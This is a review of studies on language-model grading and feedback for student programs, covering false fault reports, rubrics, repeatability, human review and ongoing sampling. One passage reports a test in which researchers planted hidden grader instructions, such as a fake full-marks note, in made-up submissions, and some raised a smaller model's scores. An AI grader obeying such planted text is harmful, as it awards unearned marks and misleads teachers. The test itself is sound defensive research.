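Yeltekin's diagnosis test is a weaker argument against labelling programs to test a model than against labelling them to train one. Every answer in it came from a misconception, so it could not measure how often a model reports a misconception where there is none. No students took part. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, wrote the questions and, with human review, judged the diagnoses.

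A model also needs more than a knowledge of Python to judge work by a particular course's standards. Some of those standards are in the task text, such as whether Rainfall returns 0 or "no rain" for an empty record, but many are unwritten. Students in the Illinois course were expected to name the input list in their explanations, and a slow solution counted as wrong in the Barcelona exam. Teachers also differ on whether `if ready == True` deserves a comment. Without this information, a model can only apply some general standard, and teachers can find out how far that standard is from theirs only by comparing the model's verdicts with their own on the same work.

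### Faults in correct programs

Al-Hossami and Bunescu included correct work when they tested whether models can find misconceptions. They took correct solutions to 25 exercises and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each one as a student with a given false belief might have written it. With 67 beliefs, this gave 1,675 programs, of which 1,063 showed the intended misconception and 612 showed none. They then put together 339 sets of four to eight programs, each set representing one student's work. In 279 sets, some programs shared a misconception, and the other 60 sets contained only correct programs.

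In the best setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a whole set at once and reasoned before answering. It was right on 93.3% of the sets with a misconception but on only 59.3% of the correct sets. In the other 40.7% of correct sets, it wrongly attributed a misconception to the imaginary student.

The test had only 60 sets, so the 95% interval for the 59.3% runs from about 47% to 71%. Even at the top of that range, the model would wrongly diagnose nearly three in ten students whose work was fine. The benchmark also understates how large the problem would be in a class, because 82% of its sets contained a misconception. If only one student in five had a misconception, the same two rates would give a precision of about 36%.

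The 93.3% may be too high, because the same model wrote the misconceptions into the code and then searched for them. Some of the false alarms may be defensible, though, because Al-Hossami and Bunescu count harmless beliefs as misconceptions, such as the belief that every local variable needs a one-letter name. A program can therefore work correctly and still show a misconception. Teachers have to decide whether such beliefs are worth reporting.

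Claude also identified 41 valid misconceptions that the researchers hadn't planned. One was the belief that `/` returns a whole number whenever the division has no remainder. A trained classifier could not have found these because it is limited to its labelled categories.

#### Why asking for faults produces them

Much of the over-reporting seems to come from what the prompt asks for. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and asked whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the results for three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short tasks.

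| Model | Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | with explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | with explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | with explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | with explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | yes or no | 25.6% | 8.5% |
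| Gemini 2.0 Flash | with explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | with explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

With GPT-4o, the longest prompt eliminated four missed errors but added 77 false alarms. Having to explain the verdict could not correct it, because these prompts asked for the verdict first. The longest prompt also asked for further work only after a "no", which probably made a fault seem likely. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) similarly suggests that having to justify and repair code biases a model towards assuming a defect.

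Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed a logic error, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model enforced a requirement that wasn't in the task. For example, a model might reject a correct Rainfall program for not handling a list with no -999, although the task says that -999 always marks the end.

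Changing the prompt can reduce the bias. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* recommends having the model list the task's requirements before it looks for faults, then check the code against each one.

These rates come from benchmark code and older models, so they may not apply to a current tool. The models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, for example, rejected far fewer correct programs. The size of the bias depends on the model, the prompt and the programs, so teachers have reason to measure it on their own students' work.

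#### Code that followed the course's examples

Feedback tools often use prompts that assume the student's code contains a fault. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, GPT-4o received an exercise from an online web development course, a sample solution and a student's failed submission, and was told to identify the main problems. For each student and exercise, the software randomly chose one of four options: no generated feedback, up to three issues with fixes, one issue with a fix, or up to three issues without fixes.

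The comparison covered 3,153 student-exercise pairs, limited to exercises the student solved within 30 minutes. Students who received generated feedback took 11% to 19% less time than those who didn't, depending on the kind of feedback, so the feedback was useful overall.

Students could also vote on the messages. They rated 14 as good and 31 as poor, and the researchers read the poor ones to see what had gone wrong. Some had more than one problem.

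| Problem with the message | Messages |
|---|---|
| It reported as a fault something the course's own examples also did | 12 |
| It recommended a fix for an older version of the technology | 12 |
| It found no problem, although the tests failed | 7 |
| It named a wrong problem and missed the real one | 4 |
| None: the message was right | 3 |

The researchers accept that the model's complaints about code resembling the course's examples could be considered meaningful, and by general standards the complaints may be valid. But a beginner who has copied the pattern from this week's lesson and then reads that it is wrong can't tell whether to trust the lesson or the tool. A model that programs better than GPT-4o could make the same mistake, because it would still lack information about what the course taught. Including the course materials in the prompt would probably help more than using a better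 model.

We can't calculate an error rate from the 31 messages because students voted on very few messages, mostly in the newer part of the course. At least half of the poor votes also came from the eighth submission or later, when students were presumably already frustrated. To estimate how often the tool criticises sound code, someone would have to judge a random sample of its messages.

### Comparing models with a course's own markers

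In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on 1,200 answers from a second-year operating systems exam in which students wrote Linux commands, for instance to copy files or change permissions. Three instructors marked every answer independently, with an average weighted kappa of 0.948. They agreed far more closely than the Java graders in an earlier section, probably because a short command leaves less room for disagreement and the instructors shared a detailed rubric.

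Four models then marked the same answers, with and without the rubric.

| Model | Weighted kappa, no rubric | Weighted kappa, with rubric | Full-mark answers marked down | Zero-mark answers given credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.821 | 0.886 | at least 105 | at least 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.859 | at least 190 | at least 118 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.767 | 0.845 | at least 176 | at least 137 |
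| GLM 5 | 0.773 | 0.838 | at least 155 | at least 38 |

The last two columns are for marking with the rubric and are calculated from the published totals. On average, an instructor gave full marks to 557 answers and zero to 350. Gemini gave full marks to only 452, so it must have marked down at least 105 answers that a typical instructor considered perfect. The minimum share of perfect answers marked down ranged from 19% to 34% across the four models. Some of the deductions may have been as small as 0.05 points, the smallest step the models could use.

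With the rubric, Gemini and Claude meet both of the testing industry's kappa criteria, while GPT's and GLM's agreement with the instructors' consensus is slightly too far below the agreement between people. Without the rubric, all four models' agreement is too far below it. The comparison slightly favours the models because the researchers measured them against the instructors' consensus, which is more consistent than any one instructor's marks.

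Reading individual answers revealed a fault in the models' marking that the kappa figures don't show. In this exam, students created files and folders in one question and used them in later ones. If a student chose a different folder name and used it consistently, the models took off marks because the path didn't match the reference solution, while the instructors saw what the student had done. Other courses' exams may not have linked questions, but they will have their own conventions that a general test of the model would never cover.

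Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues also conclude that agreement falls steadily as questions become more complex, and that teachers could therefore let a model mark the easy ones. Their figures support this only weakly. With the rubric, Gemini's agreement was almost the same on the simplest and the hardest questions, and GLM did worst on the second-easiest of the four levels.

#### What 79 submissions can say

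The Mark My Works pilot shows how badly a reasonable-looking tool can do. Qiu and colleagues gave the tool a detailed rubric, unit tests and separate prompts for judging, criticising and explaining, but its marks did not correlate significantly with the human marks on 79 submissions (correlation −0.18, p = 0.124).

"Not significant" here means that if the tool's scores were unrelated to the human marks, a sample of 79 would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 12% of the time. So the pilot doesn't show that the tool ranked students backwards. But the highest true correlation that fits the result is about 0.05, which is far too low for marking.

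A good result from the same 79 submissions would have been much less conclusive. A correlation of 0.70 would have had a range of 0.57 to 0.80, so the tool might still have fallen short of the 0.70 that testing programmes ask for.

We also can't tell from the comparison why the tool failed. Only one person marked the work, so we don't know how closely two human markers would have agreed, and the human marks clustered between 80 and 100, which left few differences for the tool to match. In some cases the tool may not have received the work. One of its comments describes the code and text as missing, while the human comment printed beside it praises the documentation.

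The 79 submissions were also the ones the tool could handle. It tried to mark 120, but flagged 41 for manual review and gave them a provisional zero, and the researchers left these out. A teacher using the tool would have had to mark about a third of the work by hand.

### Question-specific rubrics

The best-supported way to bring a model closer to a course's standard is to give it a rubric written for the particular question. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) compared such rubrics with general ones that apply to any program. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exact scores are mostly out of date. Two final-year students agreed on the human marks.

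| Student work | Kappa, general rubric | Kappa, question-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website | 0.156 | 0.646 |
| 80 answers to one Java exam question | 0.512 | 0.545 |

The specific rubrics helped a lot on the algorithm problems but hardly at all on the exam. Students can solve the algorithm problems in several ways, and the rubrics list the steps of each. For example, a program can check whether two words are anagrams by counting the letters in one table, counting them in two tables, or sorting both words and comparing them. The exam question already told students step by step what to write, so a rubric could add little. Rainfall is more like the algorithm problems, so its rubric should have separate steps for Single Loop and Clean First solutions.

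Marks also depend on how the tool uses the rubric. GPT-4o mini's marks averaged about 3 points out of 35 above the human marks when it received the whole rubric at once, but 11.5 points below them when it judged one rubric item at a time. Pathak and colleagues explain that a model checking a single item tends to give zero unless the code meets it completely. Mark My Works also divides its 100 points among 24 separately judged modules, which may partly explain why its average mark was 21 points below the human average. Qiu and colleagues suspect that their prompts were too strict.

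In the Linux exam, adding the rubric raised every model's kappa by 0.06 to 0.08, while the best and worst models without a rubric differed by only 0.05. A teacher with a few hours to spare would therefore do better to improve the rubric than to compare models.

But a good rubric itself comes from student work. The instructors of the Linux exam had refined theirs over several terms, and it listed accepted alternative solutions and common mistakes, with the deduction for each. By using this rubric, the models relied indirectly on years of marked exams. A teacher who has just written an exercise does not yet have such a list.

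In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) have a model write the rubric from the teacher's solution. A second request to the model then loosens any criterion that depends too closely on that solution, so that students who take another valid route don't lose marks. Staff review the result in 15 to 30 minutes per assignment. This saves a lot of time, but nobody has looked at a student's program at that point, so the rubric will leave out mistakes that neither the staff nor the model foresaw.

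### Different marks for the same work

A trained classifier like the nearest-neighbour one gives the same program the same label every time, but a language model may not. Hajizada and colleagues tested this by having four OpenAI models each grade the same 23 submissions five times. The submissions came from a homework assignment in a machine-learning course at Carnegie Mellon University's Qatar campus.

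| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest difference for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 1 point |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 3 points |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 5 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 6.5 points |

GPT-5 was newer than GPT-4.1, but its marks were less repeatable. Hajizada and colleagues attribute most of the difference to temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. They could set it to zero for the GPT-4.1 models, but the GPT-5 models didn't accept a value below 1. Even at zero, GPT-4.1 gave a third of the students different totals across runs.

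The samples are small, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the share of unchanged totals is too large to be luck. The 95% intervals are 45% to 81% for GPT-4.1 and about 5% to 32% for GPT-5.

Because a language model can give different verdicts on the same program, the accuracy measured in one run over a labelled set depends partly on chance. A developer can run the tool on the set several times and report the average and the spread, as long as the repeated verdicts on one program count as one case. Grading each submission several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors but takes more computation, and it won't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

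Stable marks can also be consistently wrong. Hajizada and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 171 old submissions to nine lab tests and compared its totals with the staff's. On one test from spring 2024, the correlation was 0.93, so the model ranked the 20 students much as the staff had, but its marks were off by an average of 26 out of 130. On another test, the average gap was only 4 marks out of 100. If most of the 26-mark gap was a constant shift, a teacher could correct it by adding or subtracting the same amount for everyone, but would first have to mark some papers by hand to find the shift.

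### A new model in the same tool

A test result applies only to the model, prompt and settings that were tested. Providers often replace their models, and teachers and students may see no difference in the software when this happens.

When Hajizada and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini in lab tests and left everything else alone, the average error rose from 13.6 to 21.1 marks out of 155 on one final but fell from 14.4 to 10.1 out of 111 on another test. They also planted hidden instructions to the grader in made-up submissions, such as a fake note awarding full marks. These never raised a score from GPT-4.1, but on one of three questions they raised the score from GPT-4.1 mini by an average of one point out of ten. A newer or stronger model will usually be better overall, but it can still be worse on a particular assignment.

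A labelled set is therefore worth keeping after the first test. Running GPT-4.1 over all 23 students' homework cost $2.41, so repeating a test costs a few dollars and needs no new labels. The set becomes less useful if a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between models, because the winning model's score will be too high, for the reasons given earlier.

Comparing an old model with a new one takes even less labelling. Suppose both judge 1,000 unlabelled programs as right or wrong, and they disagree on 60. Exactly one model is right about each of those 60, so a teacher can label only those, which takes about two hours. If the new model is right on 40 of them and the old one on 20, the new model's accuracy on the 1,000 programs is two percentage points higher, and a split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. The teacher still doesn't know whether the models are right about the 940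 programs on which they agree.

### Language models as judges

Reading feedback takes even longer than labelling programs, so researchers often ask another language model to grade it. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. At the University of Illinois, they collected 360 feedback messages on 90 students' explanations of short Python programs, 270 from nine teaching assistants and 90 from OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the researchers scored each message on five criteria without knowing who or what had written it, and then o1 did the same scoring.

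o1 agreed with the researchers less than they agreed with each other. On whether the feedback identifies a real flaw in the student's answer, kappa was a modest 0.44 to 0.46 between pairs of researchers and only 0.14 to 0.28 between o1 and each researcher. o1 also scored its own messages higher than the researchers did, and the teaching assistants' messages lower. Using another company's model as the judge may not remove this bias, since Chen and colleagues cite research in which it persisted across models.

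The researchers gave the feedback o1 wrote an average of 8.5 out of 10, and only two of the nine assistants scored higher. A model can thus write helpful comments and still judge them poorly. Earlier models had the same weakness. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 judged feedback from GPT-3.5 too favourably, and its agreement with human experts ranged from kappa 0.22 to 0.48.

Some of the most reassuring figures are model estimates, which affects how much weight to give them. In the classroom study by Heickal and Lan, for example, a model estimated that 2.0% of hints were incorrect. If that model recognised only one in four incorrect hints and flagged no correct ones by mistake, the true share would be 8%.

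A model's judgments are more trustworthy when the question is narrow and people check some of the answers. Al-Hossami and Bunescu used a model to check that each rewritten program showed the intended misconception. People reviewed 88 of its verdicts and agreed with 96.6% of them. Checking for one named misconception is much easier than deciding whether a comment on a program is accurate and complete. For that harder task, a teacher can still use a model's judgments on thousands of comments, then correct the total with a random sample labelled by people, as in the prediction-powered method described earlier.

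### Which labels a teacher still needs

Language models remove most of the need for training labels. A teacher doesn't have to find 300 programs with a rare misconception to build a balanced training set, or label 20 answers to each new question before using the tool. Labels can still improve a model, as an exam's own marks did in the Saudi study, but a department can now decide whether to add them after seeing how the model performs without them.

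Writing a good prompt or rubric still requires some samples of student work. Reading 20 or 30 real solutions to a new exercise will reveal approaches and mistakes that the teacher's own solution doesn't suggest. These solutions have influenced the tool, so they can't be in the test set.

Testing a large language model takes about as many labelled programs as testing any other classifier. The width of a confidence interval depends on the number of test cases and the measured rate, not on how much code the model was trained on. If 5% of students have a misconception, a teacher who wants to know how often the model misses it still has to find those students' programs. Two people also still have to agree on the labels, because a disagreement between the model and a single teacher doesn't show which of them is wrong.

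Language models do change which programs are most worth labelling. Developers of trained classifiers struggle to find enough faulty programs. For a tool that tends to invent faults, correct programs are just as important, because a model that always reports a fault would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of failed submissions. Correct programs are also easier to collect, since unit tests can pick out likely candidates for a person to confirm. The test set should include correct programs that look unusual, such as those with a rare solution structure or a pattern that appears only in the course's own examples.

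## How can teachers safely use a tool that still makes mistakes?

Even a tool that passes a careful test will give some students wrong verdicts. A course can limit the damage by sending doubtful cases to a person, letting students try again or appeal, changing what they see beside a verdict, and checking the tool's work during the term. Researchers have tried some of these safeguards with real students or real marks, but others are still proposals.

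### Passing doubtful cases to a person

For a tool that abstains when it is unsure, **coverage** is the share of cases it answers, and **selective risk** is its error rate on those cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes how such a tool can lower its selective risk by answering fewer cases.

Suppose a tool judges 300 Rainfall programs and gets 30 wrong. It rates 180 of its verdicts as high confidence (6 wrong), 75 as medium (9 wrong) and 45 as low (15 wrong). The teacher needs two minutes to read a program.

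| The tool decides alone | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Selective risk | Teacher's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every program | 100% | 30 of 300 | 10% | none |
| High and medium confidence | 85% | 15 of 255 | 5.9% | 45 programs, 1 h 30 min |
| High confidence only | 60% | 6 of 180 | 3.3% | 120 programs, 4 h |

The 45 programs with the lowest-confidence verdicts are worth checking by hand, since one verdict in three is wrong. Among the next 75, one in eight is wrong. Finding the last six errors would mean reading the other 180 programs as well, and the tool would then save no reading. Withholding low-confidence verdicts also works only if the tool's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, withholding 45 verdicts would leave the selective risk, the error rate among the remaining verdicts, at about 10%.

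#### Scoring the same answer many times

A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its mark is correct, so some researchers have the model mark the same answer several times and see how often the mark changes. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) tests one such procedure, called SURE, on a beginners' programming course for psychology students in Amsterdam. The 46 students answered 130 questions, some in code and some in words.

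Each of three small OpenAI models scored every answer 20 times. The most frequent score became the mark, and its share of the 20 scores became the certainty, so 11 scores of 0.75 gave a mark of 0.75 with 55% certainty. Any mark with a certainty below 70% went to a person. The researchers chose that cut-off using the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

SURE marked about 93% of answers correctly on the later assignments when it combined the three models' scores, compared with 91% to 95% for the four human graders. It saved between 26% and 58% of the marking time. Each model on its own saved more time, often over 80%, but marked only 78% to 89% of answers correctly because it repeated many of its mistakes too consistently for the cut-off to catch them. Review mattered most for the worst cases. The combined models alone graded one student 3.2 points too low on a ten-point scale,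 but after review no assignment grade was more than 0.4 points outside the range of the human grades.

The researchers then tried GPT-5, a much stronger model, alone and together with two weaker ones.

| Models | Course grades within the human range, no review | With review | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | about 93% |
| GPT-5 and two weaker models | 24% | 96% | about 40% |

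GPT-5 nearly always repeated its mark, whether right or wrong, so the graders received little to review. The weaker models disagreed with it often enough to expose some of its confident mistakes, but this gave the graders much more to read.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks. The software replaced each doubtful mark with one that a human grader had given earlier, without anyone regrading the work. Those graders' marks also defined the right answers and the acceptable range of grades, so the more of them the software used, the closer its results had to come to the human range.

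Marks on handwritten university exams showed the same weakness. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI system marked the exams twice, a week apart. The two sets of marks agreed almost perfectly (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but both were more generous than the human grader's.

#### Checking surprising marks

Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, looked for marks that were surprising for the student. GPT-5 marked the open-ended part of 342 first-year exams at ETH Zurich with the same rubric as the teaching assistants. A statistical model used GPT-5's marks to estimate each student's ability and each rubric item's difficulty, and from these the chance that the student would get the item right. If that chance was 0.9 and GPT-5 gave 0, the answer went to a person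 because the gap was 0.9.

Without this filter, GPT-5's total marks accounted for about 85% of the variation in the assistants' totals, which the researchers considered good enough for practice but not for an exam. When they allowed a gap of up to 0.3, the figure rose to 89% and GPT-5 decided 81% of the items alone. A stricter setting allowed a gap of only 0.2 and also sent people every item to which GPT-5 had given almost no credit. This raised the figure to 95%, but people had to mark about 70% of the items.

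One flagged exam shows how the filter can help. A strong student made a sign error early on and then calculated correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later step, but GPT-5 gave none. The low mark stood out because the student had done well elsewhere.

By the same logic, if GPT-5 wrongly rejects a right answer from a student who has done badly elsewhere, the rejection looks normal and nobody checks it. The looser setting may therefore protect strong students better than weak ones, but Kortemeyer and colleagues didn't test this. They also measured every setting on the same 342 exams, so a teacher who picked the setting with the best results would probably get slightly worse results the next year.

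Any course whose tool can defer uncertain cases should compare how often it does so for different groups of students. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) makes this comparison for software that predicts whether students will answer a question correctly, which is a different task from marking. Deferring the least certain 20% of predictions raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, and the deferral rate was between 16% and 23% in all four ability groups.

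#### Letting the tool give credit but not refuse it

In the stricter ETH setting, a person checks every answer that the tool would give no marks. This rule needs no confidence score and removes most of the danger of false alarms in an exam. It doesn't catch errors that the tool misses, and it saves little time on a question that most students get wrong.

For practice work, unit tests can determine which programs go to a language model for feedback. In the design described in *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading* (2025), the model receives only programs that fail the tests. It therefore cannot invent faults in programs that pass, as language models often do. But it also never receives faulty programs that pass because the tests are weak.

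### Second and third attempts

The Illinois exam gave students three attempts at explaining a piece of code and showed them the model answers only at the end. Of the students whose right answer the grader rejected at first, 73% got credit on the second attempt and the rest on the third. But among students who never wrote a right answer, the extra attempts more than doubled the share who got credit, to 32.9%.

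Azad and colleagues traced this to how students used the extra attempts. After a rejection, 57% of students who had been right reworded the same answer, compared with 42% of those who had been wrong. Students who had been wrong more often submitted an answer with a different meaning, and some of these guesses were accepted. A few students who had been right at first got their credit for a later answer that was wrong.

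The researchers would now allow only two attempts and deduct 10% to 30% from credit earned on the second. They haven't tested this, and a student whose correct answer the grader rejected would lose marks unfairly. They also suggest that a single attempt with a more lenient grader might work better.

A language model can also give different verdicts on the same program, so a student could resubmit a faulty program unchanged until the model accepts it. The software can prevent this by storing the model's first verdict and returning it whenever it receives identical code.

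### Why complaints can't measure errors

After the exam, students who still had no credit could ask a person to regrade their answer. The researchers judged all the answers themselves, so they could see who had been right to appeal. The last row of the table is an estimate based on the 32.9% rate.

| Final result | Students | Appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, refused credit | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong answer, refused credit | 196 | 65 |
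| Wrong answer, given credit | about 96 | no reason to |

Of the 203 students refused credit, 69 appealed, and 4 of them (5.8%) had correct answers. Among the 134 who didn't appeal, 3 (2.2%) had correct answers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If staff had reread 69 of the 203 answers at random, they would have found two or three of the seven mistakes on average, so appeals were hardly better than random checks at finding the answers that needed another look.

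The bigger problem, shown in the last row, is that appeals uncovered only 4 of the grader's roughly 103 final mistakes. No appeal system could have uncovered more than 7, because the rest gave students undeserved credit, which nobody appeals against. A teacher who judged the grader by the number of successful appeals would have thought it nearly perfect.

Teachers can't rely on satisfaction surveys to find grading mistakes. Azad and colleagues found no correlation between how accurate students thought the grader was and whether it had misgraded them. Hajizada and colleagues received no regrade requests for four AI-assisted assessments in a class of 24. Yet the system's totals differed from the staff's on a lab test in the same course, and without requests we can't tell which of those differences were mistakes.

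Appeals are still worth offering because they correct mistakes for the students who use them, and Azad and colleagues found them good for morale. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, some students accepted an AI grader for practice but wanted a person to verify real marks. But relying on students to report mistakes favours those who complain most readily. Appeals might work better where students get only one attempt, since more wrongly rejected answers would remain for appeals to correct.

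### What students see beside the verdict

It seems sensible to show model answers whatever the verdict, but the Illinois students who had them still overlooked most of the errors the tool missed. Li and colleagues had no group without model answers, so they couldn't measure how much the answers helped. They found that reading for longer made students more likely to notice an error, which supports getting students to compare their work with the model answer instead of merely showing it to them.

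Some students need more than a model answer to compare with their own. One interviewee got every question wrong, read the model answers, and could say only that they were different from what the student had written. That student would rather have talked the answers through with a tutor.

Li and colleagues suggest several changes:

- warn students that the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers
- explain a good mark point by point, for example by stating which words in the answer identify the input, so that a mistaken verdict is easier to spot
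- ask students who doubt a bad mark to go through a checklist of what a right answer must contain

All of these are untested. The checklist is meant to prompt the kind of reflection that may have protected the interviewees from false alarms.

On the Rainfall exercise, a course could replace "Correct" with "Your program passed four tests. None of them included a negative reading." It could then ask the student to work out one such case by hand and compare the answer with what the program returns, so the student doesn't have to trust anyone's verdict. It is better to hold back a full model solution until the last attempt, because students could copy it.

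#### Suggestions a student can check

*CodeStylist* (Dickey, Vento and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that presents its feedback as suggestions. Students at Purdue University would upload their code before handing it in and choose their course's coding standard, which covers things like naming and code comments. GPT-4o would then list possible violations by line and explain each one. The tool gives no mark and doesn't judge whether the program works.

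No students have tried the tool in a study yet. Seventeen teaching assistants and one instructor from a C programming course tested it for 40 minutes on code they chose. On average, they estimated that 60.7% of its feedback was correct, with individual estimates from 4% to 100%. These estimates are impressions of different files, not a measurement of accuracy.

Reliability was their chief concern. Of the 14 who commented on challenges, 8 mentioned incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete feedback. One warned that students would bring mistaken comments to the assistants, who would have to decide whether the comments were right. All but one expected students to use the tool to check style, but they rated how much students would learn from it at only 2.61 out of 5.

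Calling a comment a suggestion didn't make the staff trust it, and nobody has tested whether the label makes students more careful. Dickey and colleagues propose that ordinary rule-based software should check anything with a definite answer, such as the length of a line, and that the language model should only explain the result. They also want each comment to cite the relevant rule and highlight the code, so that students can check both. This seems more useful than a general warning, because a beginner told that the tool "may be wrong" still can't tell when it is.

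### Do teachers catch the tool's mistakes?

The Greek teachers mentioned earlier were worse at correcting an unfairly harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it. Adding an explanation doesn't solve the problem. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw it made more wrong decisions than those who saw no suggestion. This was true whether the suggestion was a bare label or came with written reasoning or highlighted text. On average, wrong suggestions misled the tutors less than the online recruits, but not when the suggestions came with written reasoning alone.

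The closest evidence for programming is a randomised trial in a beginners' course, *Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback* (Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues, 2025). Teaching assistants received AI-written feedback that they could correct before replying to students. Some assistants relied on it too much and passed on its mistakes. Students thought the feedback had improved, but their performance didn't consistently get better.

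Review may also be limited by the reviewers' own accuracy. AICET's *Codaveri AI-Assisted Feedback*, a summary from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, puts the AI's precision at 87% and the human assistants' at 88%. Reviewers who are about as accurate as the tool can improve its work only by noticing mistakes they would not have made themselves, and reading the tool's answer first makes those mistakes harder to notice.

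Other studies are more encouraging. Instructors who used *CoGrader* (2025) to mark project reports changed or overrode 64% of the AI's scores and comments on one type of criterion, so they weren't approving everything, although the figure doesn't show whether they changed the right ones. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* reports that, in a randomised trial in a large economics course, AI suggestions that teaching assistants could adopt, edit or discard improved students' essay revisions.

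Review is safest when reviewers judge the work before they see the tool's result. The SURE simulation implicitly assumed this, because its replacement marks came from graders who had scored the answers independently. Reviewing this way saves no time on the cases it covers, so it makes most sense for doubtful cases and for exam answers that the tool would reject.

A course can also test its reviewers. Suppose the organiser plants wrong verdicts on 20 programs in the review pile, and the reviewers correct 12. This suggests they catch about 60% of wrong verdicts, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. If the tool is wrong on 10% of programs, about 4% of all programs would still reach students with the wrong verdict, or more if real mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones. The organiser has to remove the planted verdicts before any student sees them.

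### Checking a random sample every term

Complaints and routine review don't show how often a tool is wrong, so someone has to keep labelling a small amount of student work after the launch. The percentages in the plan proposed below come from probability theory, not from a classroom trial. The plan assumes a tool that gave wrong verdicts on 5% of programs in its developers' tests.

1. Before the term starts, the teacher writes down the sample size, the number of errors that will stop the tool, and what will replace it.
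2. The teacher draws 60 programs by 60 different students at random from all those the tool decided alone, including the ones it marked right.
3. Two people label them without seeing the tool's verdicts and settle any differences. At two minutes a program, this takes each of them two hours.
4. If the tool was wrong on six or more, it stops sending verdicts to students or to the gradebook, and the course goes back to unit tests and marking by hand.
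5. The labellers then judge 200 new programs. The tool returns only if it was wrong on 14 or fewer.

The table shows how often six or more errors would turn up in a sample of 60.

| True share of wrong verdicts | Chance of stopping the tool |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in the original test | 8% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 15% | 90% |
| 20% | 99% |

A sample of 60 will almost certainly reveal that a tool's error rate has quadrupled, but it has only slightly more than a 50% chance of revealing that the rate has doubled. Finding three errors, the number expected at a 5% error rate, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 14%. So even if a term's sample contains no more errors than expected, the tool may have become less reliable.

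The plan will sometimes stop a good tool. Over six terms, a tool with a constant 5% error rate has a 39% chance of at least one unnecessary stop. Step 5 therefore gives a stopped tool a second test. A tool with a 5% error rate would pass it about 92% of the time, and one with a 10% rate only about 9% of the time. The first 60 programs shouldn't count towards this test, because the tool was stopped for making many errors on them.

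Teachers can learn almost nothing about a rare error from a sample of 60 programs. If 5% of students have a misconception, the sample will include about three of their programs. If the tool went from always finding this misconception to never finding it, its overall error rate would rise from 5% to 10%, and the check would miss the change 44% of the time.

Teachers can also use the labelled programs to find out what to fix. In the Amsterdam course, a rubric deducted a full point if a student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o penalised students who wrote that you can't divide by 0, and it scored 45% of the answers to that question incorrectly. After the researchers reworded the rubric to accept any explanation of the point, the models they tested scored 14% incorrectly. When two or three errors in a sample have the same cause, the teacher should find every other student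 affected and correct their marks too.

The teacher should repeat the check whenever the model changes, even partway through a term. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared the total marks, out of 100, that seven recent models gave student projects with those given by teaching assistants. Six of the models marked all 56 projects.

| Model | Average gap from the assistant's mark | Average bias | Correlation |
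|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 | −48.1 | 0.61 |

Opus 5.5 ranked the students most like the assistants did, but its marks were about 41 points lower than theirs. Just switching a course from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6 Sol would have lowered the average mark by about 38 points. The gaps might be smaller in a real course, because the models used a slightly different rubric and couldn't see what happened when the code ran. If somebody marked ten projects and compared the marks with the model's before the students got their results, a shift that large would be obvious.
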